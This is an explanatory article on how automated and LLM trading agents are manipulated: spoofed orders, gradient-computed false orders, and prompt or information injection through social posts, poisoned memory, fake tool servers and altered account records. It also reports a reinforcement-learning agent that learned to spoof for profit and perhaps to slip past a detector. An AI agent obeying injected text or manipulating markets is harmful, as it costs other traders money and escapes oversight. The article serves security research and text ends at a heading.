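# Adversarial manipulation of automated trading agents: attack vectors and how robustness is measured

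## How trading agents work and where an attacker can reach them

An automated trading agent is software that decides what to buy or sell on a financial market and places the orders itself, without a person approving each one. It bases its decisions on prices, other traders' orders, news, replies from outside services, and its own record of what it owns. Someone who can falsify any of these inputs can steer the trades, which security researchers call adversarial manipulation. To measure an agent's resistance, they usually run it on the same data with and without an attack and count the decisions that change. The share that changes is the attack success rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives a robustness percentage. How useful that percentage is depends a good deal on which inputs the testers let the attacker alter.

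### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow fixed rules. A programmer writes down a condition and an action, and the software keeps checking the condition. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, gives customers the example of buying $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. An attacker who learns or guesses such a rule knows what price will trigger it.

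Machine-learning price predictors replace the hand-written condition with a forecast. A model trained on past data takes in recent prices or orders and returns, say, a 59% probability that the price will be higher in ten seconds. A separate execution rule then buys 100 shares if the probability is above 60% and otherwise waits. It is hard to tell from the model which inputs lead to which forecast. But the execution rule still has a fixed threshold, so a change to the inputs that raises the forecast from 59% to 61% triggers an order.

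LLM trading agents leave the decision to a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can take in text as well as numbers. Some are simple, such as the one in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which is 130 lines of Python around a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Others copy the structure of a trading firm, with separate analyst, researcher, manager and trader roles that pass work to one another, and are slower as a result. One of these, TradingAgents, takes over 240 seconds per decision, according to a review of 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Designs also differ in how much they leave to the model. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) separates "adaptive" agents, in which the model picks its own tools and steps as it goes, from "procedural" ones, which run through fixed stages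 of analysis, decision and execution.

Existing oversight of trading algorithms fits LLM agents badly. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this oversight assumes that someone wrote the logic down, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day, and that the same inputs give the same output. LLM agents break all three assumptions. The lack of repeatability also makes attacks harder to test, because if an agent can decide differently on identical inputs, a changed trade does not by itself prove that the attack caused the change.

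### Agents in use in 2026

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model call outside tools and services. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts by 29 September. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, puts the broker's total at roughly 29 million customers, so about half of one percent of them had agent accounts.

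Robinhood also said that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as agents "transacting", but a tool use can be a price lookup. Thirty million a day is about 200 per account, which is more plausible for lookups than for trades.

On the same day, the broker announced that agents inside its own app were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. These agents are for people who would never set up an MCP connection. Public (2026) also began rolling out agents that monitor markets and execute trades on 31 March, and eToro and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Interactive Brokers' service, which is sometimes listed with these, does not trade automatically. According to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, "Instructions never become orders automatically."

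Robinhood's built-in agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off, and an outside agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has asked for that. Robinhood's count of 150,000 does not separate accounts where a person approves every order from accounts where the agent acts alone, so the share of accounts where the agent acts alone is unknown. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. None of these figures covers the fixed-rule programs and price predictors that professional trading firms run.

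### The order book

Most of what an agent knows about a market comes, directly or at some remove, from the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Here is a small invented one for a single stock:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | | 400 |
| $10.03 | | 500 |
| $10.02 | | 300 |
| $10.00 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 600 | |

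Each entry consists of limit orders, which are orders to buy or sell at a stated price or better. The highest price a buyer offers, $10.00, is the bid. The lowest price a seller will accept, $10.02, is the ask, and the two-cent difference is the spread. An agent that wants 500 shares at once has to buy the 300 available at $10.02 and another 200 at $10.03, for a total of $5,012. If it sold them a moment later, it would get $10.00 for 200 and $9.99 for the other 300, or $4,997 in total, losing $15 even if there were no news and no other trader had changed their mind.

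Many price predictors reduce the order book to its imbalance, (B − A)/(B + A), where B and A are the quantities on the buy and sell sides. In the table, each side totals 1,200 shares, so the imbalance is zero. If a trader enters a limit order to buy 1,200 more at $9.97, the imbalance rises to (2,400 − 1,200)/3,600, or 0.33, although nobody has traded. A trader who places such an order intending all along to cancel it is spoofing.

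An attacker can also make money from a falling price by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Someone who borrows 200 shares and sells them at the $10.00 bid receives $2,000. If the ask then drops to $9.50, the trader can buy the shares back for $1,900, return them, and keep $100 minus the lender's fee. If the price rises instead, the trader loses money.

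### One decision, from input to order

When an owner tells an LLM agent to trade one stock, the surrounding software first assembles a prompt for the model from the owner's standing instructions, the trading rules, and perhaps a limit on position size. Anyone who can rewrite that stored text controls the agent.

The software then fetches market data. In the agent that Wang and Saxena attacked, these are the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume and some indicators computed from them. Traders' orders produce the prices, a data feed carries them and a tool delivers them to the agent. A false number can enter at any of these points and will look the same to the agent, which receives only the tool's output.

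Trading agents also read text, such as news, social media posts, company accounts and analysts' comments. A public post can be only a few steps away from a trading decision. Robinhood, for example, plans to sell an $8-a-month add-on for its agents that tracks emerging narratives in social chatter about thousands of US stocks. An attacker can use text to try to give the model new instructions, which is called prompt injection, or to report something false and leave the agent to act on it under its normal instructions, which is called information injection.

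The agent also reads notes from earlier sessions and account records of its cash, holdings and completed orders. Ren and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case. On Day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the conclusion that the company has good prospects. It then buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5, and nobody investigates until a loss appears on Day 9. Deleting the headline on Day 2 would not have helped, because the conclusion drawn from it was already in the agent's memory. In the same example, the agent's records also show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800.

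From all this the model produces an order. In the notation of Wang and Saxena, slightly simplified, the agent is a function

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

where m is the market data, x is the text, a is the action (buy, sell or hold) and q is the number of shares. The last two terms are prices for closing the position later, tp to take a profit and sl, the stop-loss, to cap a loss. The broker passes the order to the exchange, the exchange matches it against the book, and a confirmation comes back for the agent to store. The next decision starts from that record. An agent that receives a false report that its purchase failed may well buy again.

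Few published designs do much to block bad inputs. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 papers in their review describes both checking where a news item came from and comparing it with other sources. Seven of the designs have public code, but none of that code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. The code also has no way to execute orders, so these are research designs rather than broker products, though builders copy them, according to the review. Robinhood does enforce one hard limit by letting an agent trade only with the money in its dedicated account. Robinhood says a connected agent can still read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

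### What each attacker can reach

The attacker who needs the least access is one who can only post text. Wang and Saxena assume the attacker has only a public account on a platform such as X, with no knowledge of the agent's prompt or model, no access to its code, and no hacked news agency. They argue that this is enough because the agent's own rules require it to treat news as evidence. They count any change from the agent's normal decision as a success, reasoning that any change has value to someone. In their example, an attacker sells short before a fake report and buys back after the agent has sold. This requires money and a brokerage account, which their threat model does not give the attacker, but the inconsistency is small because brokerage accounts are easy to get. A larger doubt is whether one retail agent's sale would move the price enough for anyone to profit. For a heavily traded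 stock, a great many agents would have to react to the same post.

An attacker who can place orders can alter the order book directly, but must tie up money and risk having the orders filled. Wang and Saxena leave spoofing out of their study because it targets the workings of the exchange instead of the agent's reasoning. That is fair for their agent, which works from daily prices. But when a price predictor takes the order book as input, spoofing the book also affects the agent's reasoning.

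An attacker who controls a data feed or a tool can change the data one agent receives without changing the market itself. Yan and colleagues did this with a fake MCP server that returned correct data until a chosen date and invented data afterwards. A second, independent price source would expose the invented data, but it would not help against an attacker who places real orders, because those show up in every feed.

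Finally, an attacker may already have access to the system and be able to edit the prompt, memory or account records. Yan and colleagues also tested this, for instance by adding invented transactions to the files where agents record their positions. Such experiments measure the damage after a break-in but not how likely a break-in is.

| Entry point | What the agent takes from it | Least access needed to falsify it |
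|---|---|---|
| Order book | Quantities waiting at each price | Placing orders |
| Price feed | Recent prices and volumes | Placing orders, if few others trade the stock; otherwise control of the feed |
| News and social media | Reports and opinions | Posting text |
| Prompt | Instructions and limits | Posting text, if the model obeys instructions it finds there; otherwise inside access |
| Tools | Data, and the means to place orders | Control of the tool |
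| Memory | Conclusions from earlier sessions | Posting text that the agent then stores; otherwise inside access |
| Account records | Cash, holdings, completed orders | Control of the tool that reports them, or inside access |

Attackers can also move up from one level to another. Someone who starts with only text and gains control of an agent can then place orders with the victim's money. Wang and Saxena treat this as a separate threat, in which a captured agent misleads other traders.

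### Why a market is unlike an image classifier

Much of the early research on fooling machine-learning models dealt with image recognition. In these attacks, someone changes the pixels across a whole picture by amounts too small to notice, and the model mistakes a panda for a gibbon, for example. Some of the mathematics also applies to trading, but the circumstances are different.

A trading agent's wrong decision is already a purchase or sale, so an attacker who took a position beforehand profits as soon as the price moves, whereas a mislabelled picture earns an attacker nothing by itself. The victim cannot undo the trade by running the model again. Exchanges cancel some trades at plainly erroneous prices, but a purchase at an ordinary price stands even if the reason for it was false, and the buyer can only resell at the prices then available in the order book. In the small book above, that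 cost $15 on 500 shares, and it could cost far more after a scare.

Manipulated order books are also harder to defend against than altered photographs. With a photograph, a defence can try to recover the original, or at least undo small changes. An order book has no original to recover, because it consists of whatever orders traders have entered, including the attacker's. The order for 1,200 shares at $9.97 is real for as long as it stands, because anyone may sell into it, so software that ignored it would be ignoring part of the market.

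## Spoofed orders in the order book

Any agent that reads the order book has to count orders that may be gone a second later. A spoofer exploits this by placing false orders on one side of the book to trade on the other side.

### One cycle in numbers

Suppose a spoofer has 200 shares to sell and offers them at $10.02. Other traders offer 300 shares at $10.03, while buyers want 200 at $10.00 and 300 at $9.99. The target is an agent that buys 200 shares at the lowest asking price whenever the imbalance, (B − A)/(B + A), rises above 0.4.

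| Step | Buy side | Sell side | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoofer's real sell order is in place | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| The spoofer adds false orders to buy 1,500 shares at $9.98 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.60 |
| The agent buys the spoofer's 200 shares at $10.02 | 2,000 | 300 | 0.74 |
| The spoofer cancels the false orders | 500 | 300 | 0.25 |

The spoofer receives $2,004. Selling to the waiting buyers at $10.00 would have brought $2,000, so the spoofer gained $4 from the false orders, and the agent would lose the same $4 if it resold at once. The spoofer can then run the cycle in reverse, using false sell orders to buy the shares back cheaply. A thousand such cycles make $4,000 before fees.

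The spoofer risks having the false orders filled. Only 500 genuine shares are ahead of them, so a market order to sell 2,000 shares will fill all 1,500. If the best bid then settles at $9.90, the spoofer has lost 8 cents a share, or $120, which equals the profit from thirty successful cycles. On these figures, spoofing loses money overall if the false orders fill in more than one cycle in 31. A spoofer who knows the agent's threshold can risk less, because 667 false shares are enough to push the imbalance past 0.4, and the loss if all of them were filled would be about $53.

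### How far from the best price

False orders placed further from the best price are less likely to be filled, but an agent may not notice them. Many predictors compute the imbalance from the best bid and best ask alone. An agent using one of these would measure 200 shares on each side throughout the example and never react. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, note that spoofers rarely use the best price, where any large seller might fill the order, and conclude that this simple imbalance is the wrong measure for detecting them.

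Fabre and Challet's own measure gives each past order a weight of v·e^(−βt)·e^(−ηδ), where v is its size, t the time since it arrived and δ its distance from the mid-price, the point halfway between bid and ask. The constants β and η set how quickly the weight fades with time and distance. They used several values of each and trained a small neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the Coinbase exchange to predict how the mid-price would move over the next second. For every new order, they then checked whether a trader who had placed it as a spoof could expect a profit.

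Based on the network's forecasts, 31% of large orders over four days could have worked as spoofs. The calculation doesn't account for why the orders were placed, so it can't show how many actually were spoofs. It does suggest that a spoofer on that exchange would have had plenty of opportunities, if the forecasts hold up when somebody acts on them.

### Related manipulations

Spoofing has several relatives, and each distorts a different input.

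| Practice | What the manipulator does | What the agent misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Places false orders at several prices on one side | The depth of the book, and any imbalance computed over several prices |
| Quote stuffing | Sends and cancels orders in very large numbers | The best prices and the rate of new orders, which may also reach it late |
| Wash trading | Buys from and sells to itself | Trading volume |
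| Momentum ignition | Makes a burst of real trades in one direction | The recent price trend |

If the spoofer above split the 1,500 shares between $9.98, $9.97 and $9.96, the tactic would be layering. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) treat layering and spoofing as close variants that both profit from traders who act on a misleading signal. Researchers use "quote stuffing" less consistently. Some mean a flood of messages that slows other traders' systems, and others mean a run of orders between the bid and the ask that looks like a bidding war.

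Wash trading and momentum ignition involve completed trades, so an agent can't protect itself from them by discounting orders that traders later cancel. They can also affect agents that never read an order book. For example, the LLM agent that Wang and Saxena attacked reads daily prices and volumes, which would include false volume but not a layered order.

### Who gains and who loses

To measure the damage spoofing does, researchers need a market that responds to the false orders. Historical data can't provide one, because the recorded orders stay the same whatever a new trader does (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023, *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*). Some researchers therefore build an artificial market out of simple trading programs.

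Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, filled a simulated market with 500 "zero-intelligence" agents, which bid at random around a private valuation, and 500 value agents, which compare the market price with their own estimate. Another ten agents traded at high speed on the order-book imbalance. Byrd then added a spoofer that bought shares, placed large bids just below the best one, waited for the price to rise, sold, and cancelled the bids. Over 1,160 simulated days, 200 of them without spoofing, the imbalance traders lost money to the spoofer. Larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit, and the imbalance trader with the fastest connection to the exchange was harmed least. The other thousand agents did better than they had without the spoofer.

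A 100-day follow-up run shows how large these transfers were. It compared two fixed strategies for the added trader, one honest and one spoofing. The table gives the average daily profit per trader in dollars.

| Traders | Number | Added trader is honest | Added trader spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added trader | 1 | 517 | 48,627 |
| Fastest imbalance reader | 1 | 1,985 | −14,827 |
| Other imbalance readers | 9 | −1,654 | −158,853 |
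| Value agents | 500 | −30 | 531 |
| Zero-intelligence agents | 500 | 55 | 2,261 |

Each column adds up to roughly zero when its entries are multiplied by the number of traders, so the losses can be traced to the traders who gained from them. The ten imbalance readers together lost about $1.44 million a day, and the spoofer collected only 3% of it. The rest went to ordinary traders who happened to be selling while the imbalance readers overpaid. Judging an attack by the attacker's profit would therefore understate the harm to its victims by a factor of about thirty.

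The dollar amounts mean little outside the simulation, because Byrd's imbalance readers follow a fixed strategy and fall for the same manipulation every day. A real firm losing $158,853 a day would switch the program off.

### Why a false bid raises the price

Wang and Wellman built a model in 2017 in which the victims can change their approach, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, extended it. Some of their traders ignore the order book. The others are "heuristic belief learners", which use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at a given price will succeed. For a bid at price P, the estimate is

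f(P) = (T + S)/(T + S + R)

where T counts recent successful bids at P or lower, S counts offers to sell at P or lower, and R counts unsuccessful bids at P or higher. The learner then picks the price with the best combination of profit and chance of success.

Suppose a learner evaluates a bid of $9.98 when T + S is 8 and R is 2. The estimated chance that the bid succeeds is 8/10, or 80%. A spoofer then bids for 200 shares at $9.99. Once that order has waited long enough to count as unsuccessful, R rises to 202 and the estimate drops to 8/210, or about 4%, because a failed bid at $9.99 counts as evidence that a lower bid would fail too. The false order doesn't lower the estimate for bids above $9.99, so the learner bids $10.00 or more. Other learners respond to the higher bids by raising their own.

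Wang and colleagues ran each simulated market 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without, under otherwise identical conditions. This applies the clean-run comparison used in robustness tests to a whole market. Spoofing raised prices in every setting with learners. With 28 traders, the learners' combined gains from trading fell by an average of 184 units, about 1% of the gains available in that market, while traders who ignored the book gained 19. The spoofer gained little from spoofing. A trader who bought low and sold high made 201.8 units without it and 206.1 with it.

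The researchers then let the traders switch among eleven strategies until none could do better by changing. Fewer traders used the order book when a spoofer was present, but in most settings many still did because it remained useful, and spoofing can work as long as they do.

Spoofing is less effective when the order book holds many other orders. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, and varied how closely its orders were spaced. The best price for the spoofer's real sell order was 10 price steps above the asset's estimated value in the busiest market, compared with 140 in the thinnest. The market maker's sell orders undercut the spoofer's, and the learning traders could see from them that shares were available cheaply. Spoofers who revised their orders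 about every 50 time steps also made 13% to 35% more than those who revised them about every 170, partly because the slower spoofers had more of their false orders filled.

Real spoofers also seem to prefer thin markets. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lee, Eom and Park, who used Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts. Lee's team found investors trying to unbalance the book with orders that had little chance of filling, usually in volatile stocks of small companies with opaque management.

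### Hiding part of the book

Spoofing relies on traders seeing the false orders, so an exchange could counter it by showing less of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested a design they call cloaking, in which the exchange keeps the full order book but hides the best few prices on each side. If it hid one level in the example above, traders would no longer see the bids at $10.00 or the offers at $10.02. The spoofer could not tell how many genuine shares were ahead of the false orders, and would have to place those orders further from the best price for traders to see them.

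The test used 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose to spoof. In the steady market, the asset's value changes slowly but traders have poor information about it, so other traders' orders are useful. In the volatile market, the value changes quickly and old orders soon become misleading. The figures below are the ordinary traders' combined gains, taken from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. Where two figures are given, the market could settle into either of two patterns.

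| Price levels hidden | Steady market | Does the spoofer spoof? | Volatile market | Does the spoofer spoof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,793 | Always | 41,710 | Always |
| 1 | 41,948 | Never | 41,593 or 41,192 | Never or always |
| 2 | 41,894 | Never | 41,211 | Always |
| 4 | 41,664 or 41,672 | 8% of the time or never | 39,680 | Never |

In the steady market, hiding one level of the order book stopped the spoofing and left honest traders slightly better off, though the confidence intervals overlap. They still earned less than the 42,225 they made with a full book and no spoofer, and this shortfall was about two-thirds as large as the one caused by spoofing. In the volatile market, every amount of hiding made them worse off. Hiding four levels reduced their gains by almost 5%, and it stopped the spoofing only because traders no longer used the order book.

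A spoofer might try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders. Wang and colleagues found that the spoofer needed several attempts per time step to benefit, and that some test orders filled, which added to the risk.

Traders can also protect themselves without the exchange's help. When learners ignored the one price level where the false orders sat, the price distortion almost disappeared. Without spoofing, they did nearly as well as before, provided the level they ignored was not the best price. But the trader has to guess which level to ignore. In this model, false orders lose some of their effect when the spoofer moves them to another level, which helps the defender, but in Byrd's simulation they worked equally well at every distance tested.

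### Sarao and the flash crash

The best-known spoofer is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. His software kept large sell orders a few steps above the best asking price and moved them as the market moved, much as the simulated spoofers do on the buy side. Gu and colleagues report that he placed $200 million of orders betting on a fall, modified or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made $40 million. The order figures are for a single day, 6 May 2010, while the $40 million came from several years of trading. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to forfeit about $12.8 million.

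On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, in what is now called the flash crash. The US authorities who charged Sarao in 2015 alleged that he had contributed to it. The official report of September 2010 did not mention him and focused on a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion, about twenty times the value of Sarao's orders. His software also withdrew its orders shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he used the same method on many other days without causing a crash.

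The case against him is that false sell orders had been depressing prices for two hours and may have driven away buyers before the big sale arrived. It is plausible that the orders contributed to the crash, but the argument that they were its main cause is weak. Wang and colleagues could settle this kind of question in their simulated market by running it again without the spoofer, but nobody can rerun the events of 6 May 2010.

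### What the law prohibits

Under US law, spoofing in futures markets means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it is filled. The Dodd-Frank Act added this definition to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. For shares, US authorities rely on broader rules against manipulation and fraud. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation focuses on effects instead. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, with an exception for traders who have legitimate reasons and follow accepted market practice. It also lists ways algorithmic traders can break this rule, such as overloading the trading system or making genuine orders harder to identify.

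Intent is hard to prove because honest traders often cancel orders too. According to one study that Wang and colleagues cite, traders cancel 95% of limit orders on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them in under a second. A market maker that withdraws a bid because the price has moved leaves the same record as a spoofer who never wanted the shares. Public data also doesn't identify who placed each order, so an outsider can't connect the false bids with the real sale. Regulators can obtain the names and sometimes also find messages or program code that reveal the plan. Byrd notes that the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one settlement of $920 million.

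### Agents that learn to spoof

A definition based on intent is even harder to apply when a program discovers spoofing by itself. Byrd replaced the hand-written spoofer with an agent that learned by trial and error, was rewarded only for profit and was never told to deceive anyone. When it could only buy, sell or wait, it made $405 a day. When it could also place bids below the market price and cancel them, it made up to $120,997 by spoofing. Byrd's detector, which rates a sequence of twenty actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing), gave it an average of 0.755. Under the regulator's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd suggests that the law may not cover such an agent.

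Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, reach a similar result mathematically. In their model, the manipulation comes from a sequence of individually harmless orders, and they find that conditions on Nasdaq favour algorithms learning it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on AI risks in finance, reviews such work and concludes that spoofing by trading agents arises often. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence comes largely from simulations whose designers made spoofing possible and profitable. How often this happens in real markets is unknown.

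Byrd also tried to train the agent not to spoof by multiplying its reward for each profitable sale by one minus the detector's score. The average score fell to 0.072 and the daily profit to $19,987. Byrd describes this agent as profitable without spoofing, but it may have found a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. It still made about fifty times as much as the agent that couldn't spoof, and most of the imbalance readers still lost over $86,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent couldn't spoof. The detector had learned from variations on a single hand-written spoofer, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only suppress behaviour the detector recognises.

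Deliberate spoofers can train against a detector too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer kept adapting its orders to evade a series of improving detectors. The spoofer got past them, but its disguised orders moved the market less, so a detector can limit the damage even when it fails to catch the spoofer.

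## Computed changes to market data

Spoofers rely on rules of thumb, such as the idea that extra bids make other traders expect prices to rise. An attacker with a copy of the victim's prediction model can do better by calculating which small changes to the model's input will shift its forecast most. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations. The main trading experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used small models, so their results are preliminary.

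### How the calculation works

Training a neural network involves comparing its forecasts with what happened and measuring each error with a loss function. A common loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. This loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.30 when p is 10%. During training, software adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker tries to raise the loss by changing the input instead of the weights.

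To do this, the attacker needs the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each input number. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the input, f the model, y the correct outcome and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss. The attack raises each input number by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise, so ε limits the size of the change. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. An attacker who wants a particular forecast replaces y with that outcome and changes the input to lower the loss instead.

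The changes can be tiny because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 6,000 recent prices by either 0.001 or −0.001 and predicts a rise if the total is above zero. The total is −0.03, so the model predicts a fall. Moving one price by a cent changes the total by 0.00001. Moving all 6,000 by a cent, each in the direction that raises the total, adds 0.06. The total is then 0.03, and the model predicts a rise. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.0008.

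An attacker who can't see inside the victim's model can train a substitute on similar data, compute the changes using the substitute, and try them on the victim's model. The changes often fool that model too, which researchers call transfer.

### False orders for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, applied the method to order books. Their models reduce the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices to one number, the size-weighted average:

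SWA = (Σ pᴮsᴮ + Σ pˢsˢ) / (Σ sᴮ + Σ sˢ)

In this formula, p is a price, s is the number of shares at that price, and the superscripts B and S mark the buy and sell sides. If buyers want 1,000 shares at $10.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.02, the average is $10.01. Another 1,000 shares offered at $10.02 raise it to about $10.013. Because a false sell order raises this average but lowers the order-book imbalance from 0 to −0.33, an attacker has to know which of the two the victim uses.

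The models take in one minute of these averages, recorded every hundredth of a second, and predict whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Goldblum and colleagues trained three types: a linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs; a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network; and an LSTM, a neural network that processes data in time order. The data came from the Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia in September and October 2019. For each stock, the researchers used the first hour of trading on 20 days, 16 for training and four for testing.

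The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The published standard error is about half a percentage point, based on 10,000 test samples. But those samples all come from four hours of trading, which contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, so the real uncertainty is probably more than one point. Some of the models may therefore have had little predictive skill for an attack to reduce.

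To add false orders to recorded data, the researchers had to work out how long each one would have stayed in the book. Their simulation adds the order's shares to every later snapshot at the same dollar price until a trade occurs at that price, then treats the order as filled. It has to find that price again in each snapshot because the data list prices by rank, and an order at the third-best price can become second-best without its price changing. The researchers can also use the simulation to compute the gradient of the forecast with respect to each order.

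Goldblum and colleagues measured the size of an attack in three ways. Cost is the change in the attacker's wealth over the minute, before fees. Capital required is the money the attacker would need if every order filled. Relative size is the attacker's shares as a percentage of all the shares in the book during that minute. The average cost was under $1, because few orders filled in such a short time and prices rose about as often as they fell. The researchers therefore limited the capital required, rather than the cost, to $100,000 per attack.

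| Stock and model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, computed orders | Average capital required | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| GE, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| GE, MLP | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
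| GE, LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

The computed orders overturned 80% of the Ford MLP's correct forecasts. Random orders worth more than $2 million did much less damage, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise. That slightly overstates their robustness, since the random orders lowered the Ford MLP's accuracy to 33.1%, no better than guessing.

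Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and about a fifth as many were traded. An attacker can only add whole shares, and when the order book holds few of them, each one moves the average a lot. Rounding to whole shares then removes the fine adjustments computed from the gradient.

Nobody could carry out this version of the attack on a live exchange. The attacker would need to know the correct forecast, which means knowing what will happen in the next ten seconds, and would have to choose the minute's first orders after seeing its last prices. The researchers point out both problems and treat the attack as a way to find weaknesses in a model before anyone trades with it.

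### Orders prepared in advance

An attacker can use a universal perturbation without knowing future market data. The attacker uses past data to compute one series of orders that pushes the forecast towards a chosen outcome in as many minutes as possible, then places the same series in a new minute. Each order has a fixed time and a fixed rank in the order book, such as third-best price, rather than a fixed dollar price.

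Goldblum and colleagues computed one such series using the linear model and another using the MLP, then tested both on all three Ford models. The false orders made up about 1% of the order book.

| Model under attack | Fooled by orders computed on the linear model | Fooled by orders computed on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These percentages cover only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the attacker's target. They leave out the nearly two-thirds of forecasts that the models got wrong even without an attack, although a trader would have acted on those too.

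The LSTM resisted the direct attack best, but it was the easiest to fool with orders computed on other models. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. If so, its good result against the direct attack came from a weakness in the attack.

The computed series for making a model predict a fall consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this both as faking downward momentum and as exploiting the model's tendency to predict that prices will return to their average. The second explanation fits the formula better, because the final sell orders raise the size-weighted average and the model predicts that it will fall back.

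The capital would be no obstacle on a live exchange, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact model. But the substitute models in this test used the same stock, training data and averaging formula as their victims, all of which an outsider would have to guess. Speed is another problem. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that the attack is limited to thinly traded stocks, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker's orders are in place. Goldblum and colleagues had their best results on the two more heavily traded stocks, but they used recorded data, in which the attacker's orders arrive instantly.

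### When other traders react

Recorded data also omit other traders' reactions, which could help an attacker or disrupt the planned sequence. In a simulated market in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), a sell order for 60 lots at the best asking price lowered the price much more when some traders responded to the order-book imbalance.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) tested computed orders in a simulated market whose traders do react. The market has one market maker and 40 investors, half of whom always buy and half of whom always sell. The market maker raises its buy and sell prices by 10% if the order book holds more buy orders than sell orders, and lowers them by 10% if it holds fewer. The attacker doesn't know this rule, so it trains a substitute model to predict the next price move from the order book. It uses this model to compute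 which quantities to change, then places orders of one lot each at up to 20 price levels.

The market maker earned an average of 177,000 per simulation without an attacker. Computed orders reduced its earnings to 67% of that amount, and random orders of the same size reduced them to 71%, so random orders did almost nine-tenths as much damage. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average. As in Byrd's spoofing simulation, most of the money went to bystanders, here 40 investors whose average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000, a combined gain of about 80,000.

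Miot concludes that adversarial trading can work in a concrete trading setting, but acknowledges that a profitable version would need more work. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that someone willing to lose money can harm a market maker. Even this result depended on a market maker that was unusually easy to harm, because a real one wouldn't move its prices by 10% over one extra lot.

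### Altering the data feed

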